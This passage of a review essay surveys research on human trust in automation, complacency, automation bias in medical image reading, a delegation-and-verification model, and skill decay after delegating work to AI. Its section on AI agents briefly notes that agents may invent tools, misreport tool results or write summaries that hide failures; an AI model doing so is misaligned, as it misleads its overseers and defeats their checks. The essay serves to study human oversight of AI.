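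Chung and Yang estimated an average success gain of 2.21 and an average failure gain of 1.88 among the Bayesian decision makers, so failures did not get extra weight. With those gains, trust in a system that is right 90% of the time would settle at 0.91 even if the person noticed every failure. The 43% threshold therefore depends on the illustrative gains of 20 and 50, and many people may have no such safety margin. The disbelievers' average gains were 0.43 for successes and 6.48 for failures. At 66% reliability, their trust would settle at only 0.11.

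Other researchers have found different numbers of types. In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*, Liu, Akash and colleagues (2021) showed 138 participants recordings of an automated car driving through ten intersections, sometimes braking late and hard. They grouped the participants by 12 features, including initial trust and how fast it fell after rough braking, and found two types. The 102 "confident" people started with more trust and lost it more slowly than the 36 "skeptical" ones. The number of types evidently depends on the features researchers use and perhaps on the task. The studies agree more closely that a minority, around a fifth or a quarter in the two larger samples, trusts automation much less than the rest.

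Sorting people in this way improves prediction. Liu and colleagues found that using separate models for the two groups reduced the error in predicted trust by about 30% compared with one model for everybody. Grouping by age, gender or driving style improved predictions by at most 11% and sometimes made them worse.

Knowing a person's type before they start work would be useful. Chung and Yang predicted it from seven personal characteristics, such as neuroticism and expectations of automation, and were right 70% of the time. Labelling everyone a Bayesian decision maker would also have been right for 70% of their sample. That guess would miss all the disbelievers and oscillators, while their method identified most of them, but the test group contained only about 26 people.

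Whether failures and successes affect trust differently can also be estimated from data for each person. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) uses an update rule that switches between two sets of coefficients, one for good performance and one for poor performance. The rule can therefore describe a person who loses trust faster than they gain it, as well as one who gains and loses it at the same rate. Williams and colleagues fitted the rule to 51 people who supervised a formation of search robots, and grouped them by how strongly their trust carried over after each kind of performance.

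### Ways of measuring trust

All these models are trained on people's ratings of their own trust, which depend on the scale used. Yang and colleagues gave their participants three scales at the end of the experiment. For the aid that was right 90% of the time, average trust was 82 on the single slider that people had used throughout, 72 on an eight-question scale and 65 on a twelve-question scale. The longer scales cover matters such as deceptiveness and familiarity, which the slider leaves out. A hospital that compared one of these scores with the AI's accuracy to judge whether trust was well calibrated could reach a different conclusion with each scale.

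Repeated questions also interrupt the work, but asking less often reduces accuracy somewhat. Guo and Yang's error was 0.059 when people gave a rating after every second trial and 0.085 when they gave one after every 25 trials.

Behaviour is easier to record than attitude. Chung and Yang counted how often people followed the detector without looking at the pictures themselves. Disbelievers did so on 18% of trials and Bayesian decision makers on 42%, so attitude and behaviour matched in this study. But reliance does not depend on trust alone. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, needed trust, self-confidence and each person's general leaning for or against automation to explain 61% to 87% of the variation in how much people used the pasteurisation plant's automatic controllers.

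Some researchers treat trust as a hidden state and infer it from what people do. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) estimates the probability that a person is in a high-trust state and compares it with the person's own ratings. The estimates and ratings broadly agreed, but only after averaging over sets of three trials and taking medians, which can hide disagreement in individuals.

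Physiological signals might allow trust to be measured without asking people about it. Guo and Yang review attempts to detect trust from brain activity, skin conductance and eye movements, and warn that the sensors can be intrusive and noisy. The signals are also ambiguous, since a difficult scan could make a reader sweat or stare just as much as a suspicious answer from the AI. Misreading them matters most when a system acts on the estimate, as the trust and workload controller of Akash and colleagues does.

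### Trust in language models

Chung and Yang's participants learned after every trial whether the detector had been right. People who ask a language model about an unfamiliar subject seldom get such feedback, and the model's mistakes can be hard to spot. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of 192 people, describes hallucinations as false but linguistically plausible statements. People who cannot check an answer have to rely on visible cues, such as how a system communicates (*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, 2026), but fluent writing is a poor cue if wrong answers are as fluent as right ones.

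In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured how much feedback affects trust in an AI assistant. Students answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the researchers instructed the model to argue for the right answer always, half the time or never. In the fifth, they instructed it always to disagree with the student, on a question the student had been unsure about. Students in one experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation, while those in a separate experiment did not. The table gives the share of students who adopted the model's answer in the fifth conversation.

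| The model's record in the first four conversations | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, the model's record made no difference. Even with feedback, most students followed a model that had just been wrong four times in a row. In a third experiment, the model argued against the correct answer each student had been most confident in. With feedback, it persuaded 67% of students if it had always been right before and 21% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

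In the second experiment, students who got no feedback followed the always-right and always-wrong models equally, yet they rated the always-right model as being wrong less often, with averages of 3.0 and 4.0 on a seven-point scale. A questionnaire alone would have suggested that they had partly recognised the bad advice.

Trust in these models also started high. In a fourth experiment, which gave feedback and used the newer GPT-5, the language model won 83% of disagreements in the first conversation, while human advisers won 50%. By the last conversation, the language model's share had fallen to 55% if it had been right half the time and risen to 90% if it had always been right. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly begin with high trust and lose it when they see mistakes. But one of their exploratory comparisons shows a gain from a perfect record, so the evidence that trust falls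 after mistakes is stronger than the evidence that it does not rise after successes.

These results bear on the assumption that an unnoticed failure counts as a success. If it did, trust should have risen among the students who got no feedback, but in the second experiment the rate at which they followed the model did not change systematically from one conversation to the next. An answer that people cannot verify may instead leave both counters unchanged, so that the initial trust persists. Five conversations are too few to decide between these two rules, and the high starting level left little room for a rise. The experiments also used a model instructed to persuade, which is a harsher test than ordinary use.

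Evidence on how trust changes over longer periods is weaker. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) found that university students who used ChatGPT more often trusted it more, and that those who better understood how language models work trusted it less. Frequent use may build trust, but people who already trust a tool also use it more. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed people through three rounds of questions and suggests that their trust in AI for complex technical tasks may have outgrown their ability to verify its answers.

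For the image reader, feedback is slow and uneven. A biopsy can reveal a false alarm within days, whereas a missed tumour may be discovered a year later or at another hospital. The reader could learn to distrust the AI's positive findings and trust its negative ones, even if it is wrong equally often on both. The Beta model cannot represent this difference in trust because it has a single pair of counters and, as Chung and Yang acknowledge, treats a false alarm and a miss as the same kind of failure.

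## Complacency: why checking falls off

Complacency means checking a system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. It differs from trust, because an operator can trust a system and still check it. Accident investigators used the word before anyone had measured the behaviour. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) note in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* that NASA's incident reporting system already had a category for complacency, which its manual defined as self-satisfaction based on an unjustified assumption that all was well.

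### The 1993 experiment

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes operators miss failures. In the main experiment, which the 1992 report describes in detail, twenty-four adults did three tasks at once in a simple flight simulation. They kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks by hand, while automation monitored four gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a gauge's pointer drifted off centre. The automation usually detected this, lit a red warning and fixed the fault within four seconds. When it failed to detect the fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

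For one group, the automation's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block for half of the group, and 9 of the 16 for the other half. For another group, its reliability alternated between those two levels from block to block.

Both groups began at a similar level. From the second block onwards, people whose automation varied in reliability caught significantly more of its failures, and the gap grew. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, gives average detection rates of 82% when reliability varied and 33% when it was constant. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off. The constant-reliability group then improved but did not catch up.

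When monitoring the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. They could evidently see the failures, but missed them when other work competed for their attention. Parasuraman and colleagues encouraged this by telling participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges were automated, though they also told them to supervise the automation because it was not completely reliable. A hospital gives image readers much the same mixed message when it introduces an AI to save time and then asks them to oversee it.

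People whose automation missed seven faults in every block monitored it about as badly as people whose automation missed two, which is hard to explain by trust alone. The trust models would predict lower trust in the worse system, and presumably more checking. However, each of these subgroups had only about six people, so the experiment could have failed to detect a moderate difference. Parasuraman and colleagues attributed the result to people forming a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, which its unchanging behaviour then reinforces, even if the device is mediocre.

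### Where attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey's review connected complacency and automation bias, two problems that researchers had mostly studied separately. In their account, both come largely from how people divide their attention. An operator with several tasks gives more attention to the manual ones and less to the automated one. If the system then fails to raise an alarm, the operator misses the problem. If it gives wrong advice, the operator may not look at the information that contradicts it, or may look without taking it in.

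They found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not remove complacency. Automation bias occurred in teams as well as individuals, and persisted despite training and instructions to verify the system's output. Training in which people experience actual failures is a partial exception.

A recent study of breast screening, *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, used a camera to track where ten readers looked as they read 60 cases. The readers came from the British screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. Six weeks later, they read the same cases with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the AI missed the cancer in 14 of the cases and raised a false alarm in another 14. On the cases it missed,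 the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

The AI's false alarms did much less harm. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that readers looked at them more briefly than at the same areas without AI, but still dismissed most of them correctly. Their eye movements changed only where the AI was wrong. This fits the attention account, since a false mark draws readers to a spot where they can see that nothing is there, while a missing mark gives them no reason to look. The study was small, and the AI was wrong far more often than it would be in ordinary screening, where most women have no cancer for it to miss. But because the study compared readers with their own unaided performance, it is good evidence that the AI made them do worse on these cancers.

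### Does a missed failure prove complacency?

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to inferring complacency from missed failures. An operator with several things to watch cannot watch them all continuously. Even an ideal observer, who divides their attention in the best possible way, looks only occasionally at a system that rarely fails, and will miss a failure that comes and goes between looks. A missed failure therefore shows complacency only if the operator looked less often than the ideal observer would have. Moray and Inagaki also warn, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for what "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

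Suppose the image reader has time to check only 20 of the 60 scans they pass to the AI. If the AI's errors are scattered at random, the reader will find only a third of the errors on average, even if they check those 20 scans perfectly. A reader who checks as many scans as the schedule allows can therefore have about the same detection rate as the constant-reliability group in 1993.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tested the objection. It calculated the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and compared this with data from earlier experiments. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than this ideal. But their efficiency improved over time, whereas growing complacency should have reduced it.

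There are two replies to the objection. The first is that, in the 1993 experiment, the group whose automation varied in reliability had the same three tasks and the same amount of time as the constant-reliability group, but caught far more failures without doing detectably worse on the other tasks. The constant-reliability group could therefore have monitored better without doing much worse on those tasks. The second is that researchers can measure checking directly. In a study that Parasuraman and Manzey discuss, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had people supervise a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers worked out which readings a person needed to look at to verify each diagnosis, and counted how many the person looked at. On average, people checked less than they needed to. This method meets Moray and Inagaki's standard, but only for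 tasks in which researchers can say what a sufficient check would be.

### What a check is worth to the operator

Any such standard has to weigh the cost of checking against its benefit. A check takes time, and it helps only if the system is wrong and the operator notices. It is worth making when

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose the AI gets 2% of delegated scans wrong and a reader who checks its answers catches 80% of the errors. Each error caught saves the reader 30 minutes of later work, and each check takes one minute. The expected saving per check is 0.02 × 0.8 × 30 = 0.48 minutes. This is less than the minute the check takes, so a reader who counted only their own time would stop checking.

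The patient's loss is far larger. If a missed tumour counts for as much as 100 hours of the reader's time, or 6,000 minutes, the same check is worth 96 minutes. A reader who stops checking is therefore complacent given the patient's stakes, even though the choice is sensible given their own. Most readers care about their patients, so few would reason this selfishly, but a long list of waiting scans pushes everyone in that direction.

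The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably.

Making the AI more accurate can increase the number of errors that get through. With the figures above, checking is worthwhile for the reader only when the AI's error rate is above about 4.2%. If the rate is 5%, the reader checks every answer, catches 80% of the errors and lets through one wrong answer per 100 scans. If an update then cuts the error rate to 2%, the reader stops checking and lets through two wrong answers per 100 scans.

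Readers also have less reason to check as their skill falls, because they catch fewer errors. In the next table, the AI again gets 2% of scans wrong and a check takes one minute, but catching an error saves the reader 90 minutes.

| Chance of catching an error | Expected saving per check | Does the reader check? | Errors that get through per 1,000 delegated scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.44 minutes | Yes | 4 |
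| 60% | 1.08 minutes | Yes | 8 |
| 50% | 0.90 minutes | No | 20 |

As a reader's skill declines, the number of missed errors rises slowly at first. It then jumps when the reader's chance of catching an error drops below about 56%, because the reader stops checking. A hospital that tested only its readers' skill would see a gradual decline and might not expect the jump.

Fatigue affects the other side of the inequality by making each check slower or more unpleasant. The operator also has to estimate the error rate, and unnoticed failures make that estimate too low.

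### A model of delegation and verification

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, analyse this decision more generally. Their worker chooses two things: the delegation level, d, and the effort to put into verifying the AI's output, s, both between 0 and 1. If the worker detects an error, they redo the task themselves. The probability that a task ends in success is

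p(d, s) = (1 − d) × p_w + d × p_a + d × (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × p_w

Here p_w is the worker's success rate when working alone, p_a is the AI's success rate, and φ(s) is the chance that the worker detects an AI error with effort s. The three terms cover tasks the worker does alone, tasks the AI gets right, and tasks the AI gets wrong but the worker successfully redoes after detecting the error. More effort raises the chance of detection, but each extra bit adds less. How fast the chance rises depends on α, the worker's "verification reliability", or ability to detect the AI's errors.

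The worker gains b from a success, loses ℓ from a failure, and pays for the effort of working and checking. Once they have delegated a task, the net benefit of verifying it is

Φ(s) = (1 − p_a) × ((b + ℓ) × p_w − C_w) × φ(s) − C_v(s)

C_w is the cost of doing the task by hand and C_v(s) is the cost of checking. The formula is a more detailed version of the earlier rule. It multiplies the AI's error rate by the chance of detecting an error and the value of correcting it, then subtracts the cost of checking. The value of correcting an error is reduced because the worker has to redo the task and may still get it wrong.

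Huang and colleagues prove that a worker's best choice is always to do everything by hand, delegate everything without checking, or delegate everything and check. A small change in ability can switch a worker abruptly from one of these to another. In an extension of the model where delegation carries a growing penalty as the worker hands over more, the worker may delegate only part of the work, and the change is smoother.

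The institution has its own gains and losses, usually larger than the worker's. With the paper's illustrative values, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The following table applies those values to two workers who differ only in how reliably they verify the AI's output. For both, doing a task by hand counts as a loss of 2 units.

| Worker and best choice | Success rate | Worker's utility | Institution's utility |
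|---|---|---|---|
| Either worker, before the AI | 75% | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| Weak verifier (α = 0.1), who delegates without checking | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Strong verifier (α = 1), who delegates and checks | 80% | 4.1 | 8.6 |

Both workers are better off with the AI, but the institution gains from only one of them. The weak verifier knows exactly how often the AI fails and still doesn't check, because their checks would catch too few errors to be worth the effort. Huang and colleagues call this rational over-delegation. It can happen even when workers don't overestimate the AI, but it gets worse when they do.

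In the model, a better AI can also lower the quality of the work. If the AI were right 55% of the time, the weak verifier would do the tasks by hand and succeed in 75% of them. If the AI's success rate rises to 65%, this worker prefers to delegate, and their own success rate falls to 65%.

To show how a hospital might estimate the quantities in the model, Huang and colleagues used data from clinicians who read chest X-rays with and without AI. Working alone, one clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 17 of 38 cases (44.7%). With the AI's output, the clinician matched them in 15 cases (39.5%) and took about a third less time per case. The AI alone matched them in 14 (36.8%). From these figures, Huang and colleagues infer that the clinician detected only 9% of the AI's errors, but with so few cases, one correct reading more or less would change the estimate greatly. They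 present this as an illustration of the method, not a test of the model.

The 1993 experiment is some evidence against a purely rational explanation. People who weighed the benefits and drawbacks of checking should have checked automation that missed seven faults per block more than automation that missed two, but participants did not detectably do so. Incentives and attention probably both matter, and they call for different responses. Showing operators the system's true error rate could correct a mistaken belief, but it wouldn't help when checking isn't worth the worker's effort. The model is also static, and Huang and colleagues' conference slides list learning and deskilling among the things it still leaves out.

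### Experiments with wrong AI advice

The largest effects come from experiments in which the advice appears alongside the case. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed these ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

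| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers were wrong more often than right when the advice was wrong. But nothing depended on their answers, and an AI that got 12 of 40 mammograms wrong would be much worse than those in clinical use.

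Training doctors in AI may not be enough to stop them accepting its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors. Sánchez notes that all of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. For one group, the researchers put serious errors into the model's advice on three of the cases. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, that group scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnosis than the other group, which scored 84.9%. The trial had no untrained doctors, so it cannot show how much the course helped.

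Both studies compare people who received bad advice with people who received correct advice, rather than with people who received none. Part of the gap in performance therefore comes from the help that good advice gives, so the harm from bad advice is smaller than the whole gap. The eye-tracking study avoids this problem by comparing readers with their own unaided performance.

Other studies count how often people go along with an AI's mistakes. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (2026), the AI was wrong in 12% of cases. Readers followed it in 70% of the cases where it missed a problem and about three quarters of those where it raised a false alarm. Some would have made the same mistakes alone, since they were much less accurate without the AI. Although readers followed many of its errors, the AI's help raised a standard measure of their overall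 accuracy from 68.9% to 90.0%.

Bad advice can also lead doctors to make the wrong decision after reading the images correctly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) gave radiology residents wrong estimates of breast cancer risk in a simulation. In 19.4% of the cases that residents had classified correctly from the images, their management decision followed the wrong estimate. An audit of image classifications alone would have missed these errors.

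Several studies found much less bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a judgement that had been on the correct side of a 25% threshold. Correct advice led them to fix a wrong judgement in 29 assessments, so by this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good. Under time pressure, the harmful reversals were no more frequent, but the resulting errors were larger. The 7% is not comparable with the error rates in the mammography experiment, because the 560 assessments include those where the advice was right.

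*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Like the pathology study, this one measured whether people switched from their own answer to the AI's. Having to form an answer first may protect people from following incorrect advice, although these studies also differ from the mammography experiment in many other ways.

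People may be more critical of an AI than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), a second reader reviewed a first opinion from either a person or an AI. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. But the AI produced more false alarms, so final accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader (80.8%) than with a person (85.0%). In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell about equally in both cases. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be how people respond to advice from any source.

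Evidence from routine care is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), a randomised trial in real clinics, tested whether doctors simply adopted a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could not reliably distinguish notes by doctors who had received the assessments from notes by doctors who had not. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but does not show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

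Wrong advice also has to be weighed against how often the advice is right. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomised 105,934 women, in which AI-supported reading raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the reading workload by 44%. Experiments that plant many errors show that people can be misled, but they don't measure how many patients this harms in practice. Even when average results are good, readers may still miss the errors that remain.

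### When the system is an AI agent

The image reader checks one answer against one scan. An AI agent might instead collect a patient's earlier scans, measure how a growth has changed, draft the report and book a follow-up. The person overseeing it has many steps to check, and a mistake in an early step can affect all the later ones.

Suppose a job has 100 steps, each with an independent 0.5% chance of an error. Checking a step takes a minute and catches 80% of errors, and each error caught saves the user two hours. Checking one step therefore saves an average of 0.005 × 0.8 × 120 = 0.48 minutes, which is less than the minute it takes. Yet the chance of at least one error in the job is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39%. If looking over the finished result takes five minutes and reveals 30% of faulty jobs, it saves an average of 0.39 × 0.3 × 120 = 14 minutes, well over the time it takes. A sensible user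 would approve every step unread and look only at the end, which would leave more than a quarter of all jobs with an undetected error.

Experienced programmers appear to take similar shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which developers supervising coding agents treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. But a plan written in advance cannot show mistakes made in carrying it out, and tests catch only the kinds of error that somebody thought to test for.

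Agents also make errors harder to catch. They produce reasoning, plans and intermediate results faster than people can read them, and may scatter them across several components. An agent may invent a tool that does not exist, misreport what a tool returned, or write a summary that hides a failure. The developers in the research that Mitchell and colleagues cite had become so distant from the code that they struggled to find and fix even simple problems. In terms of the checking rule, long chains of work increase the effort a thorough check takes and make a quick one less likely to succeed.

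Checking at the end is also too late for some mistakes. If an agent has deleted files, moved money or made private data public, the user may find the error but be unable to undo it. A user could reasonably approve harmless steps quickly and examine irreversible ones closely, but only if the approval requests show clearly which steps are irreversible and are few enough that they don't all look alike.

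Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback. If users approve an agent's actions without checking them, and developers train the next agent on those approvals, that agent could learn to repeat the mistakes the users missed.

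## Skill: how practice builds it and disuse wears it down

Checking an AI's answer helps only if the reader can still recognise an error. That ability comes from practice. For more than a century, psychologists have measured how people gain and lose skills, but most of their studies concern people who stopped doing a task altogether. These studies are an imperfect guide to what happens when people delegate part of a task.

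### Learning curves and forgetting curves

People get faster with practice, quickly at first and then more slowly. The power law of practice describes this pattern:

T(x) = T₁ × x^(−b)

T(x) is the time a person takes for task number x, T₁ is the time for the first task, and b, between 0 and 1, sets how fast they learn. If a new image reader takes 20 minutes to read the first scan and b is 0.2, each doubling of experience cuts the time per scan by 13%. The 1,000th scan takes 5.0 minutes and the 10,000th takes 3.2, so 9,000 more scans of practice cut the time per scan by less than two minutes.

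The power law describes speed, while a hospital cares more about accuracy. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, notes that accuracy has no equivalent law, and that people who concentrate on speed tend to make more mistakes. The power law may also describe groups better than individuals. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort reported in 2000 that an exponential curve fits individual learners better.

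Hermann Ebbinghaus published the first forgetting curve in 1885. He measured "savings", meaning how much less time he needed to relearn something than to learn it the first time. People often call his curve exponential, but *Some data on the shape of the forgetting curve* points out that his formula was not. A common alternative is a power law:

R(t) = R₁ × t^(−d)

R₁ is what a person retains after one day, t is the number of days and d is the decay rate. If d is 0.1, the person has 79% of R₁ after 10 days and 63% after 100. An exponential curve that matched the values for days 1 and 10 would leave 8% after 100 days.

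Rubin and Wenzel (1996), in *One Hundred Years of Forgetting*, fitted 105 formulas to 210 published data sets. The power law was among the four best, which they found hard to tell apart. A hospital that tests its readers for a few weeks therefore cannot extend the curve to predict what they will retain after several years.

### Why spacing helps

People remember more if they spread their practice over several sessions than if they do it all at once. Murray, Horner and Göbel (2025), in *A Meta-analytic Review of the Effectiveness of Spacing and Retrieval Practice*, found that spacing had a small to medium benefit in mathematics. However, Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues (2006) discuss an earlier review in which longer gaps between sessions sometimes failed to help.

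The Predictive Performance Equation, which Walsh and colleagues introduced in 2018 in *Evaluating the Theoretic Adequacy and Applied Potential of Computational Models*, represents this benefit as slower forgetting. Its central formulas are:

strength = N^c × T^(−d)

d = d₀ + m × average of 1 / ln(gap + e)

N is the number of times a person has practised, c is a learning rate, and T is the average time since those practice sessions, with recent ones counting more. The decay rate, d, depends on the gaps, in seconds, between sessions. Long gaps make the last term small, so the memory fades more slowly. Another formula converts strength into predicted performance.

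Suppose d₀ is 0.05 and m is 0.5. Someone who studies examples of a rare tumour one minute apart has a decay rate of 0.17, while someone who sees one a day has a rate of 0.09. Each time T grows tenfold, the strength of the memory falls by 33% in the first case and by 19% in the second. The equation does not explain why wider spacing slows decay, but it may be because people pay less attention to something they have just seen. According to Gluck, Jastrzembski and Krusmark, researchers have validated the equation on tasks ranging from memorising word pairs to medical skills training.

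### A model of learning, breaks and forgetting

Industrial engineers wanted to know how much slower workers would be after a break in production. Jaber and Bonney's learn-forget curve model, published in 1996, answers this by converting what a worker still remembers into an equivalent number of tasks. Jaber and Sikström (2004), in *A Note on “An Empirical Comparison of Forgetting Models”*, set out its equations, which simplify to:

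N′ = N^(1 − q), where q = log(1 + B/t) / log(1 + D/t)

N is the worker's experience before the break, N′ is what remains afterwards, B is the length of the break, t is the time the worker spent gaining the experience, and D is the length of break that would erase it. Without a break, q is 0 and the worker keeps all of that experience. If the break lasts D, q is 1 and the worker is back at the level of a single task. The next task takes T₁ × (N′ + 1)^(−b).

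The reader in the earlier example needs about 660 hours to read 10,000 scans. Suppose they then stop reading scans, a month has 160 working hours, and they would forget everything in ten years.

| Length of break | Experience retained | Time for the next scan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 scans | 3.2 minutes |
| 1 month | 5,560 scans | 3.6 minutes |
| 6 months | 880 scans | 5.2 minutes |
| 1 year | 250 scans | 6.6 minutes |
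| 2 years | 56 scans | 8.9 minutes |

In the first month, the reader loses almost half of their experience but slows down by less than half a minute, because the learning curve is nearly flat at that point. A department that tracked only reading times could easily overlook this loss.

The model has had mixed results on real data. Nembhard and Osothsilp ranked it last of 14 models in 2001, using data from the inspection of car radios. Jaber, who helped create the model, refitted it with Sikström to data from the same study and got an average error of 0.102, compared with 0.110 for a leading rival. They attributed the earlier figure of 1.62 to a fitting mistake. The breaks in these data lasted only 4 to 12 days, so the result is weak evidence of what happens after months or years.

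The model also cannot represent fast relearning. In the example, the reader first reaches four minutes per scan after 3,125 scans. After a six-month break, they would need about 2,240 more to reach it again, only 28% fewer than the first time. In early experiments that Tatel describes, people regained old skills in much less time than they had needed to learn them. One researcher learned to type, then tested how fast he could relearn it 25 years later and again after 50 years, when he was over 80. Fast relearning would help a reader who returns from a sabbatical, but not one who must work alone as soon as the AI fails.

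### How much skill people lose

In 1998, Arthur and colleagues published the best-known meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) of skill loss. According to Tatel, it combined 189 data points from 53 articles. People lost almost nothing within a day and about 1.3 standard deviations after more than a year, though only three data points covered that long a gap. A loss of one standard deviation would take someone from the middle of a group of newly trained people to about its 16th percentile. The average loss was larger after one to seven days (1.0 standard deviation) than after one to three months (0.65), probably because different studies used different tasks.

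Tatel and Ackerman's *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) is much larger, with 1,344 measured changes in performance from 457 reports. It covers skills that involve movement, such as inserting a breathing tube. Without regular use, accuracy fell by a further 0.08 standard deviations per month, and speed by 0.06. People lost half of what they had gained in training after about 6.5 months for accuracy and 13 months for speed. Tatel's dissertation, an earlier version of the same analysis, gives these predicted losses in standard deviations:

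| Measure of performance | 3 months after training | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.18 | 2.12 |
| Speed | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 1.66 |
| Both combined | 0.77 | 0.96 | 1.33 | 2.07 |

The predictions come from straight-line fits, which cannot hold indefinitely. Training had raised accuracy by an average of 1.49 standard deviations, so a loss of 2.12 would leave people worse than before they were trained. There is also little data on long periods. Of the 493 periods without regular practice in the dissertation's main analysis, nearly half were shorter than a week and only 14 were longer than a year.

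Tatel suspects that the true losses are larger, because people often relearn during the test and some had probably used the skill during the gap without the researchers recording it. In 378 of the 1,352 comparisons in the dissertation, performance was better after the gap than before it. But *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a 2010 meta-analysis of workplace training, found a smaller average loss (0.38) and no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of disuse. Ackerman and Tatel wrote in *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) that definitive answers "remain elusive".

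None of these figures should be applied directly to the image reader. The 2025 review excludes tasks that don't involve substantial movement, and Tatel names visual search, a large part of reading a scan, as one of the excluded tasks.

### What makes a skill fragile

Mental skills seem to fade faster than physical ones. Arthur and colleagues found average losses of 1.15 standard deviations for mental tasks and 0.75 for physical tasks. A reader may therefore lose more skill than the review of movement skills implies.

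Skill at tasks with a fixed sequence of steps, such as dismantling a rifle, may fade faster than skill at continuous tasks, such as keeping a sight on a moving target. *Forgetting and the Learning Curve* (Bailey, 1989) contrasts computer operation, in which forgetting can be considerable, with cycling, in which it may be negligible. The meta-analyses are less consistent. Arthur and colleagues found larger losses for continuous tasks, but most of the continuous tasks in their data were also mental tasks, which could explain the result. In Tatel's data, continuous tasks were clearly better retained only on measures that combined speed and accuracy.

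In Tatel's analysis, people retained skill better on complex tasks than on simple ones, and better on real tasks than on laboratory exercises. Since the real tasks were also more complex, Tatel could not tell whether complexity or realism mattered.

Learning a skill more thoroughly at the start probably protects it. A 1992 meta-analysis that Tatel cites found a moderate benefit from continuing to practise after reaching proficiency. Arthur and colleagues found little evidence of such a benefit, but 87% of their studies did not report enough information to test it. If the benefit is real, a reader who starts using AI after 20 years of practice is better protected than one who starts in their second year. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, list the effect of initial skill on AI-related decay as an open question.

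Cash and colleagues also distinguish learned skills from basic abilities such as working memory and selective attention. Training on one mental task mostly improves performance on that task and does little for general abilities. They infer that people who hand a task to AI may lose the skill for that task but are less likely to lose the underlying abilities. Decades of delegation, or delegation that starts in early childhood, could still have broader effects.

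### Four skills in one job

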